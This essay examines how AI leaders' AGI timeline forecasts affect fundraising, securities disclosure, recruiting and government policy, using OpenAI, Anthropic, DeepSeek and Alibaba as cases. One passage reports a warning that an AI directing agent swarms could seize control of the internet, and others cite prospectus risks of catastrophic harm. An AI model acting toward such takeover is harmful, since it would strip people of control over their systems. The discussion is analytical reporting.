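In February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and a further $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Amazon confirmed the two sums when the deal was announced.

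GeekWire then found in Amazon's securities filings that Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but that two events can force it to. One is a listing. If OpenAI notifies Amazon after filing confidentially, Amazon has four weeks from the notice to pay, or five business days from the public filing, whichever is later. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would give Amazon only five business days. Amazon redacted the definition, so outsiders don't know what the event is.

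Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This leaves open whether the milestone is AGI, though GeekWire took it as a signal that it was not. His statement rules out a contract like Microsoft's, in which AGI ends the investor's rights, but is consistent with one in which AGI requires the investor to pay. The milestone could equally be a revenue figure or the completion of some data centres.

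If AGI is the event, besides a listing, that would trigger Amazon's $35 billion payment, the contract sets a deadline of sorts for it. Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028, two years and ten months after signing, if neither event has happened. That date would not be a forecast by Amazon, because a listing seems likely to come first, and OpenAI can collect the full amount by going public in 2027. The filings also tie the money to a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement, and Amazon's commitment ends if that agreement does.

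The whole funding round raised $110 billion, including $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. To justify that price by the invented $5 trillion prize alone, ignoring OpenAI's existing business, an investor would need to give the company a 22 percent chance of winning the prize if AGI were three years away, and a 59 percent chance if it were ten. A sceptic about early AGI could still have bought the shares, but only by expecting a great deal from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products.

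### What a company may say before and after it lists

American securities law makes it safer for a chief executive to predict AGI on a podcast than in a prospectus. The general rule against fraud covers sales of a private company's shares, but an investor who sues has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. "We could have AGI within a few years" is a very good example. A leader who publicly gave a 60 percent chance by the end of 2030, while telling colleagues 10 percent, would be in much more legal danger. The law therefore gives some protection to predictions that are too vague to check.

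The rules tighten when a company prepares to list. It may not offer shares to the public before it files publicly, and regulators can treat publicity that builds demand as an offer. For this reason, Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus in 2004. A company listing for the first time may keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, but the rule that protects this does not cover forecasts. It may also meet privately with large institutional investors, who could hear dates that never appear in public.

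Claims in the prospectus carry the most risk. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An honest opinion that turns out wrong generally does not make the company liable, but under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that predicted AGI in 2027 in its prospectus might therefore have to disclose that its own researchers expected 2032.

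The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbour for their forecasts. A company is protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, a plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, so the same sentence about AGI can be riskier in a prospectus than on a later earnings call.

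Altman and Amodei both kept making forecasts while their companies prepared to list. About two months after OpenAI's confidential filing, Altman told *TIME* that the company would have AGI internally by the end of the year. Anthropic had disclosed its own plans on 1 June. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that an AI able to seize control of the whole internet, by directing a swarm of agents, might be only six to 12 months away. His warning covers March to September 2027, although it dates a danger and not AGI. Both men had been saying such things for years, which probably made it easier to argue that they weren't trying to sell shares.

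#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) published its registration statement, or S-1, on 26 October. Ortutay found that 93 of its 335 main pages set out risks to investors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks Anthropic lists include the possibility that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

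Anthropic was much less definite about the pace of progress than Amodei has been in his essays. It warned investors that its models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In a passage that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, it also wrote that errors in current models could carry over into later ones built with their help, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration in development until "after it has occurred". A company that may fail to recognise an acceleration while it is happening can't promise to predict one to the year. Amodei could consistently hold both views, since a person can give odds on something he might not see coming, but his essays give a firmer impression than the risk factors do.

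In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) drew ten main conclusions from the filing, none of which was a date for powerful AI. He identified "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan and reported that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The plan he describes is a staged claim much like Wu's, in which AI improves AI and the company that gets there first wins. He also thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing down the danger.

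Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's shares make sense without an early date for AGI. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) argues that buying them is rational only for someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence. Gruber was responding to a Reuters report on an earlier version of the prospectus, which gave a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 and $518 billion in future spending on computing and infrastructure. He also dismissed the idea that the company was already profitable.

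Mowshowitz read the accounts very differently. He attributed an $80 billion loss to notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its share price rose, which used no cash. By his account, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second. Another year at that growth rate would bring quarterly revenue to about $74 billion. The rate is unlikely to last, but an investor could pay a high price because of it without having any view on superintelligence.

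Gruber's case is better about what comes next. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. The money will be due on fixed dates, so demand for Anthropic's models has to grow fast enough to cover it. That doesn't strictly require AGI, but someone who expected AI to stay near its present level would have reason to worry about those commitments.

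OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so outsiders can't see whether it mentions a date for AGI. When the company announced the filing in June, it said that it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. Under the rules above, predicting AGI in public may be one of them.

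### Raising money in China without a date

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), was fully subscribed even though Liang gave investors no year for AGI. Momentum Works says the round was completed in May 2026, somewhat earlier than other reports say, and that Liang contributed 40 percent. Outsiders therefore provided about 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, or roughly 4 percent of what OpenAI had raised in February.

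According to the transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, he used almost none of the arguments suggested by the present-value formula. He gave no estimate of T when two investors asked how soon continual learning would arrive. He also played down V, saying he "absolutely" did not believe developers of large models could take most of the profit from AI. He expected three or four serious competitors to remain in China, where prices were already low enough for a price war. He expected no company to earn a windfall, though those that controlled their costs would earn a bit more than the rest.

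Instead, he offered a business that could survive without AGI. He spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers this year and thought the company would be close to a net profit the next. In the worst case, he said, selling access to its models could support a listed company, and DeepSeek would put everything into that service if technical progress stopped. When an investor asked whether the company resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang said it did not, because DeepSeek has to make money and the government "won't give me a single cent."

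This fallback makes the date less important in the same way as the $500 billion business in the earlier example. Low spending helps too, since each year of delay costs little. And Liang's 20 billion yuan may have reassured investors more than a date would have. A founder can name a year at no cost, but he loses his own money if the company fails. (He also wanted to keep control, so the investment isn't a pure sign of confidence.)

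Investors could also supply their own dates. In 2024 Liang had said that AGI could take two, five or ten years. An investor who gave each of those equal weight would value the hypothetical $5 trillion prize, at a 20 percent chance, at about $500 billion. An investor who assumed a wait of exactly five years would reach about the same value. The average of Liang's three numbers is closer to six, but discounting makes the early dates count for more than the late ones. A leader who declines to choose a year therefore loses less than it might seem, provided that his listeners think an early arrival is possible.

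DeepSeek's round shows that a well-known developer can raise billions without giving a date for AGI. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek would have raised if it had given one, and it is weak evidence about a company that needs $100 billion.

#### Alibaba's share price

Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose by about 9 percent, to their highest level in almost four years, on the day in September 2025 when Wu presented his roadmap to superintelligence, but the roadmap may not have been the cause. In the same speech, Wu said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already promised for AI infrastructure. The company also released its largest model to date, Qwen3-Max, and announced a partnership with Nvidia on tools for robots and self-driving cars. Any of these could have moved the price by itself.

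Nobody can tell from a single day's trading how much of the 9 percent came from each of the four pieces of news. It would be more informative to watch the shares after a speech in which Wu repeated the roadmap and announced nothing else. His talk in Wuzhen six weeks later comes fairly close, except that he also called superintelligence far off, which, by the formula, should have reduced its value.

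Alibaba did not need the roadmap to raise money, either. About two weeks before the speech, it sold $3.2 billion of interest-free bonds, convertible into shares, mostly to pay for data centres. It had a large cloud business to show investors, and could expect to repay the bonds even if superintelligence never arrived.

The law doesn't stop Wu from giving a year for AGI. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and the company routinely cites the American safe harbour for forward-looking statements when it reports its results. He could forecast AGI on an earnings call with much the same protection as an Alphabet executive.

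#### Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of large models, listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Each raised more than half a billion US dollars, and MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on their first day. Both companies' listing documents described AGI as a long-term research aim rather than a product with a delivery date. Investors must have been paying mostly for expected growth, because the existing businesses were small. Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan, and its loss was more than nine times as large.

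If the Chinese report is right, Moonshot's application is confidential, like OpenAI's. Yang's description of AGI as a direction would be easy to put in a prospectus, because it gives no date that investors could sue him for missing.

A company that includes a profit forecast in its Hong Kong listing document must state its main assumptions, its accountants must report on the calculations, and the bank sponsoring the listing must confirm that the directors made the forecast after careful enquiry. A predicted year for AGI is not a profit forecast unless the company attaches a sum to it. The prediction would still fall under the general requirement that a listing document must not be misleading, and Hong Kong has no equivalent of the American safe harbour.

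Since 2023, the Hong Kong stock exchange has let specialist technology companies list before they have much revenue. A company with annual revenue below HK$250 million (about $32 million) has to set out a credible path to that level and say how long it expects that to take. Because the forecast is about revenue, investors can check it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Whether the dates are for investors

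An early date for AGI is worth money to an AI company, but that does not show that its leaders chose the date to raise money. Critics of the companies often make this inference, and the timing of some predictions can seem to support it. Altman posted his "few thousand days" essay on 23 September 2024, and OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round nine days later. But newspapers had reported a valuation of about $150 billion weeks before the essay, close to the final $157 billion. A company that spends half of every year negotiating with investors will also be negotiating when its chief executive makes about half of his predictions, whatever his reasons for making them.

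OpenAI's valuation rose more than fourfold between October 2024 and February 2026, from $157 billion to $730 billion. Over nearly the same period, Altman's outer limit for superintelligence stayed at about 2035. Coming 17 months closer to that date would, by itself, have made the payoff worth about 22 percent more. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have come from elsewhere, most obviously from OpenAI's revenue and investors' own opinions about its chances. Altman may have influenced those opinions in ways other than moving this date.

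The fundraising explanation fits Hassabis worst. Alphabet pays for his laboratory from its huge advertising profits, so he has no funding rounds to close, yet he has given more dates than either of the others. In October 2026, after he had stopped running the laboratory, he said AGI was two to three years away, one of his earliest dates for its arrival. He may own a good deal of Alphabet stock and could still benefit from optimism, but one remark about AGI is unlikely to have much effect on the share price of a company that size.

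Amodei's case is less clear. In September, as Anthropic's listing approached, he asked the industry to slow down, which by the formula should have lowered the company's value. But Anthropic presented the offering to investors as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, as Ortutay noted. A warning can be part of the pitch, because someone who thinks a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous may well expect it to be profitable too.

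Investors' choices can also make early dates more common among prominent leaders, even if every leader is sincere. Suppose 100 founders give honest estimates, half saying 5 years and half 20, and investors back the companies they expect to pay off soonest. Most of the companies large enough for journalists to quote will then have leaders who say 5 years, even though raising money didn't change anyone's estimate.

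Evidence of motive would have to come from a leader giving different dates to different audiences, such as telling investors 2027 in the same month that he was planning his staff's work around 2033. No one has shown that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis did this. Anthropic's first earnings calls will provide a weaker test. Amodei will have legal protection there that he didn't have in the prospectus, and if he starts giving shareholders years for powerful AI, the law was probably a large part of why Anthropic was so vague in October.

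## What dates do in recruiting

A researcher who joins an AI company commits years of work to it, so a near date for AGI can change her decision much as it changes an investor's. Suppose a doctoral student with two years left has an offer from a laboratory. Finishing her degree would take up a fifth of the time in which she could help build AGI if she thinks it is ten years away, and two-thirds if she thinks it is three. She may also believe that people at the laboratory during those three years will have more influence on the result than anyone who comes later. The near date makes the job look both more important and shorter, which makes long hours easier to accept.

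Equity also makes an early AGI date more attractive to recruits. An employee with most of her wealth in one company might reasonably discount later money more steeply than an outside investor would. At a discount rate of 25 percent a year, a payoff in three years is worth about 4.8 times as much to her as the same payoff in ten.

But a near date also shortens the career she is being offered. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but a student who began a five-year doctorate this autumn would not finish until 2031. Some junior jobs may already be disappearing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. The students with the most reason to hurry may therefore find relatively few openings.

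Burnout is another risk. Suppose one researcher works 70 hours a week for two years and then has to stop, while another works 45 hours a week indefinitely. At 50 weeks a year, the first works 7,000 hours, and the second passes that total after a little over three years. Working 70 hours a week is the better plan only if AGI arrives before then, and only if the seventieth hour is as useful as the tenth. If the company keeps moving its date, the first researcher may not learn that she chose the wrong plan until she is exhausted.

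A near date can also put off people who don't believe it. Someone who thinks AGI needs several undiscovered ideas may suspect that a company expecting it in two years won't pay for the slow work of finding them.

### Dates in adverts, memos and resignations

In July 2023, OpenAI used a date to recruit researchers. Its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and invited machine-learning researchers to join a new team that would work out how to control it. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He still called the problem urgent and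 soon went to work on it at Anthropic, so doubt about the date was not why he left.

At Google, the best-known staff memos express urgency without giving a year. In February 2025 co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini that the "final race to AGI is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week, *The New York Times* reported. Hassabis's note of August 2026 called AGI "close at hand". Both men could assume that their readers already had a rough date in mind.

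Several people have left AI companies because they thought AGI might arrive soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027.

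The most prominent recent case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. His options were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. They would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The prospect of an early payoff may well have kept others who shared his doubts from leaving.

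Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express more of them in private. If he is right, the public warnings are not simply exaggerations for investors. But he named nobody, and he was describing fears about the technology, not private dates for AGI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, traced their different choices to the argument that stopping would only give the lead to a less worried competitor. Hubinger seems to accept this as a reason to stay, and Coxon does not.

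A near date makes both choices more urgent, so it can't settle that disagreement. Having less time is a reason to be at the company now if Hubinger's work reduces the danger, but a reason to leave now if a researcher's presence mainly helps the company go faster.

Departures do not necessarily slow the industry, either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, but it has lost some of the goodwill that helped it recruit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His acquaintances are not a representative sample, but they belong to the community from which Anthropic drew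 most of its early staff.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the American public many of the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

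*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026) summarises, in Korean, the different methods the two surveys used. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees internally and did not weight their answers. If the company was already near its present size, only about a quarter of its staff took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 members of the public from an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Its respondents could also choose "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, but counting them would have put the public figure between 31 and 34 percent, so this difference in method does not explain the gap.

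The survey also does not show that staff believe Amodei's dates. An employee who expects the first Nobel-level discovery in late 2030, almost three years later than he forecast at Davos, still counts towards the 91 percent.

One survey can't show whether Anthropic attracts people who already expect rapid progress, whether working there persuades people to expect it, or whether doubters leave. If Anthropic hired 100 people and 60 of them expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, persuading 31 of the other 40 would raise the share to 91 percent. The share would also reach 91 percent if nobody changed their mind but 34 of the doubters quit, leaving 60 believers among 66 employees.

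There is some evidence for both attraction and persuasion. Nolan reported that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members had come to rank AI among the most neglected risks, so they presumably had strong views about AI before they joined. As evidence for persuasion, Sacher and colleagues found that 59 percent of staff say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Seeing that every day could easily change an employee's expectations.

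Opinions can also shift without anyone changing jobs. 박정환 noted that the public figure had risen from 39 to 44 percent when Morning Consult repeated the survey in the second half of September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and Coxon's posts had spread, but the survey can't show whether either caused the rise. The gap also exists outside Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which used a survey of adults from August 2024, had already found the public and experts far apart in their predictions. But AI experts both chose the field and spent years working in it, so comparing them with the public also can't separate the effects of the two.

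Comparing Anthropic's new employees with its early ones would not help much, because the early ones came disproportionately from the safety community. The company would need to ask recruits about their beliefs about AGI before they start, a year later, and when they leave. That would track their beliefs, but it would not show whether a date from Amodei had led any of them to apply.

### Curiosity at DeepSeek

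Liang recruits by describing the problem. In his July 2024 interview, a journalist asked how DeepSeek could attract people when it neither raised money nor sought publicity. "Because we're tackling the hardest problems," he replied, in ChinaTalk's translation. He said he hired for passion and curiosity, and that his researchers often cared more about research than money. The team behind the DeepSeek V2 model was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, and none had returned from abroad. Liang thought China's best researchers were underrated because so few companies gave them original work. If he was right, DeepSeek had a hiring advantage that a San Francisco laboratory, with several rivals nearby offering similar work, would not have.

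The freedom he described meant that anyone at DeepSeek could use the company's training chips without approval. One young researcher's personal interest led to multi-head latent attention, which uses less memory to keep track of the text a model is processing. DeepSeek formed a team that spent months getting the idea to work. The method needed only 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the usual one, and helped DeepSeek cut its prices so far that larger Chinese companies had to follow.

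By 2026, if the leaked transcript is accurate, Liang was explaining more specifically how he kept staff. He said assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that staff generally did no overtime and had no performance targets. He argued that research needs a relaxed environment. According to ChinaTalk, he has also said that a person can concentrate for only six to eight hours a day. On that view, a researcher who works 70 hours a week gets little more done than one who works 45, even without burning out.

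Liang's audience affects how much weight these statements deserve. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, says Liang was speaking to staff, who would have known whether he was telling the truth about their hours. But the circulated Chinese transcript opens with Liang welcoming investors, who could not easily check what he said and had good reason to worry about researchers leaving. Neither Royle nor ChinaTalk quotes an employee on the subject.

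He said at that meeting that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees would not have come if they had been thinking about money, but that other temptations appeared once the work proved so lucrative. Curiosity may therefore be a better explanation for why people joined in 2023 than for why they stay in 2026.

DeepSeek is also unusual in China. The 72-hour "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, remains common in the technology industry although it has been illegal since 2021. Companies evidently don't need a date for AGI to demand such hours. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, called the schedule a "great blessing" in 2019, and some Western investors now recommend it to start-ups, Royle reported.

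### Moonshot and ByteDance

Yang's appeal to recruits was closer to Liang's than to OpenAI's, though he was more selective about how people think. In February 2024 he said he valued learning over experience, especially the ability to unlearn what had worked before. He thought someone who had built YouTube from nothing might find AI products harder than a newcomer would. He wanted researchers who kept the end goal in view without getting lost in refining details, according to ChinaTalk. He also intended to keep Moonshot small, since he thought building AGI would not take many people and that later models would improve themselves. He gave one date about employment, guessing that the AI industry might have plenty of established job roles in five years, or by 2029.

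In January 2025 Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, started a programme called Seed Edge for uncertain, long-term work on AGI. Chinese media reported that participants would have longer assessment periods than other staff and computing power reserved for them. DeepSeek gives every researcher some unassigned time, whereas ByteDance, a much larger company, protects a particular group from its usual expectation of quick results.

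### Deadlines and long research

An open-ended goal probably suits research better than a dated one when nobody knows the method. In the earlier example of a project that depends on luck, the breakthrough was more likely to come after the first two years than during them. A researcher who expects a competitor to reach AGI in two years has good reason to drop such a project for something surer. One with no date in mind can continue, though she may spend too long on an idea that will never work.

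Deadlines are more useful when the method is known and people have to coordinate. Liang seems to agree, since he gave investors a time for fixing the shortage of training data but none for continual learning. A date can also be distant enough to leave room for exploration. DeepMind hired people for a 20-year mission and produced AlphaFold ten years into it, so how far away a date is may matter more than whether there is one.

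The little evidence on recruiting doesn't separate the effect of a date from those of pay, computing power and prestige. Anthropic's recruits hear early dates from Amodei, but they also get high salaries, valuable shares and some of the best models to work with. DeepSeek's recruits hear no date, but they join China's most famous AI laboratory and can use its chips without asking permission. A company could learn more by sending researchers one of two otherwise identical job adverts at random, one with a year for AGI and one without, and comparing who applied.

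## What dates do in policy

A government that expects dangerous AI in 2027 has to decide which measures can be ready by then, while one that thinks AI might one day become dangerous can keep studying the problem. Suppose a government needs 18 months to hire and equip a team that can test new models. It has to start by July 2025 if it expects dangerous models in January 2027, but can wait until July 2033 if it expects them in January 2035. A company that wants the team now therefore has good reason to mention the earlier date.

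An early date doesn't have to be likely to justify a precaution. Suppose the team costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage, but only if it is ready in time. Hiring it now is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the models arrive early. A measure that costs $5 billion and prevents the same damage would need a chance above 50 percent. "As soon as 2026" can therefore justify a cheap precaution without justifying an expensive one.

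Near dates also favour measures that governments can take quickly. A president can sign an order in a day, and the Commerce Department can restrict a chip within weeks. A treaty or a nuclear power station usually takes many years, which is too long to be much use to someone who expects AGI in two.

### Anthropic's request to the White House

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI plan should include. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with a submission that dated powerful AI twice. In the introduction, the company wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A page later, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was firmer on its website, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

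These are an earliest possible date, a forecast and a promise, and an official could have taken any of them as the timeline. The promise has the latest deadline but is unqualified, and it makes powerful AI the responsibility of the president then in office rather than his successor.

The submission's definition was also a little easier to meet than the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. It required systems to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, while the essay required them to be smarter. It no longer required millions of fast copies, although the submission kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

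Anthropic used this date to justify many requests to the government. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department, and to give the institute access to classified computers. It wanted faster security clearances for people in the industry, a secure channel between laboratories and intelligence agencies, and tighter limits on chip exports. It also proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to those tasks.

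Some of these requests depend on the date much more than others. Giving officials AI assistants would be useful even if models never improved again. The request for electricity depended on the date most. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by that year. That is about as much generating capacity as the United States added in 2024, so the government would have had to start almost at once.

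The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave no year for powerful AI and did not adopt the 50-gigawatt target from Anthropic's submission. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected that submission, and welcomed its support for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing. Anthropic still wanted stricter export controls and a transparency standard. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

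It is hard to attribute any of this to the date. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, many from companies that also wanted faster permits for power lines and data centres. An administration that wanted to build could accept those requests without believing that powerful AI was two years away. Belief in the date might have mattered more for the requests that would reduce the industry's sales or make it disclose more, but those were less successful.

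### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He asked Congress to require AI companies to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and thought such a federal standard could then replace state laws.

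This argument for a short timeline is stronger than the request for electricity because it also works for people who don't share the timeline. Someone who thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years would still give it a 50 percent chance of arriving during the ban. Only someone who was fairly sure that nothing important would happen before 2035 could ignore the point. Congress could have repealed the ban early, but passing a law quickly is difficult, and companies that benefited from the ban would have lobbied to keep it.

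Supporters of the ban also argued from urgency. They said that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down while China caught up. This argument is also stronger if AGI is near, because a six-month delay would then matter more.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei had opposed the ban, but many others opposed it for reasons that did not depend on when AGI would arrive. The 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who opposed it mostly wanted to keep their power to protect children, consumers and artists. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, represents Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

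The vote affected Anthropic's later plans. The company supported state transparency laws, and *Policy on AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay setting out its position, credits the company with helping to pass SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

If the ban had passed, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced those three laws until 2035. By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. The essay argues that the risks "are clearly here" and calls for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. That argument is based on what AI can already do, so it would still apply even if powerful AI came later than Amodei expects.

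The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them in court, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

### Chips and the length of the race

Timelines matter most in arguments about selling advanced chips to China. Amodei based one on the forecast in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. If China could not get the millions of chips that powerful AI would need by 2026 or 2027, he argued, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have it. Their lead might be temporary, but they could make it last by using the AI to build better AI. By this reasoning, export controls had to hold for only a few years to have a lasting effect.

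The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Whether that matters depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China can import 2 million advanced chips a year and makes none. With controls, it makes half a million in the first year and doubles its output every year.

| Years from now | China's total chips without controls | China's total chips with controls |
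| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 6 million | 3.5 million |
| 4 | 8 million | 7.5 million |
| 5 | 10 million | 15.5 million |

The controls leave China with well under half the chips it would otherwise have had if AGI arrives in two years, but with more if it arrives in five. Supporters of the controls would reject the assumption that China would make no chips if there were no controls, since Beijing had been paying for a domestic industry for a decade. They would also doubt that Chinese output could double every year without the best foreign machinery. But two officials who accepted the table could still want opposite policies because they expected AGI in different years.

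Anthropic's main request in its March 2025 submission was to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale in China within the existing limits. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. Anthropic also wanted a lower limit on orders that many countries could place without review. The limit was then 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

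The government did restrict the H20 in April 2025, but Anthropic's success was brief. In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The government had meanwhile dropped the rule that contained the 1,700-chip limit.

Officials who favoured sales made an argument that makes more sense if the race is long. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. That dependence would take years to build and would be useful only if the race continued for years afterwards. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. If he believed that, he had reason to reject the main premise of Amodei's case for controls. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's revenue also mattered,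 so the disagreement about dates is only part of the explanation.

OpenAI used a different date in its own letter to the science office, describing China as "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk. In 2017 China's State Council had set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. That industrial target, which did not refer to AGI, became a deadline in OpenAI's lobbying.

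### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration had resisted most proposals that might slow AI companies down since early in Trump's second term, but in 2026 it began to oversee the most capable models. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, and that the final order allowed only 30 days.

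A short timeline makes such reviews seem more necessary, but it also makes the delay seem more serious. A ninety-day review takes up about 12 percent of a two-year timeline but only 2.5 percent of a ten-year one. A president who thinks the decisive two years have begun will therefore be reluctant to wait three months, even if he agrees that the models are dangerous.

The administration seems to have changed its mind because of a model rather than a forecast. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. Anthropic had asked for government testing 15 months earlier and included a date in its request, but it got much more of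 what it wanted once officials could see what a model did.

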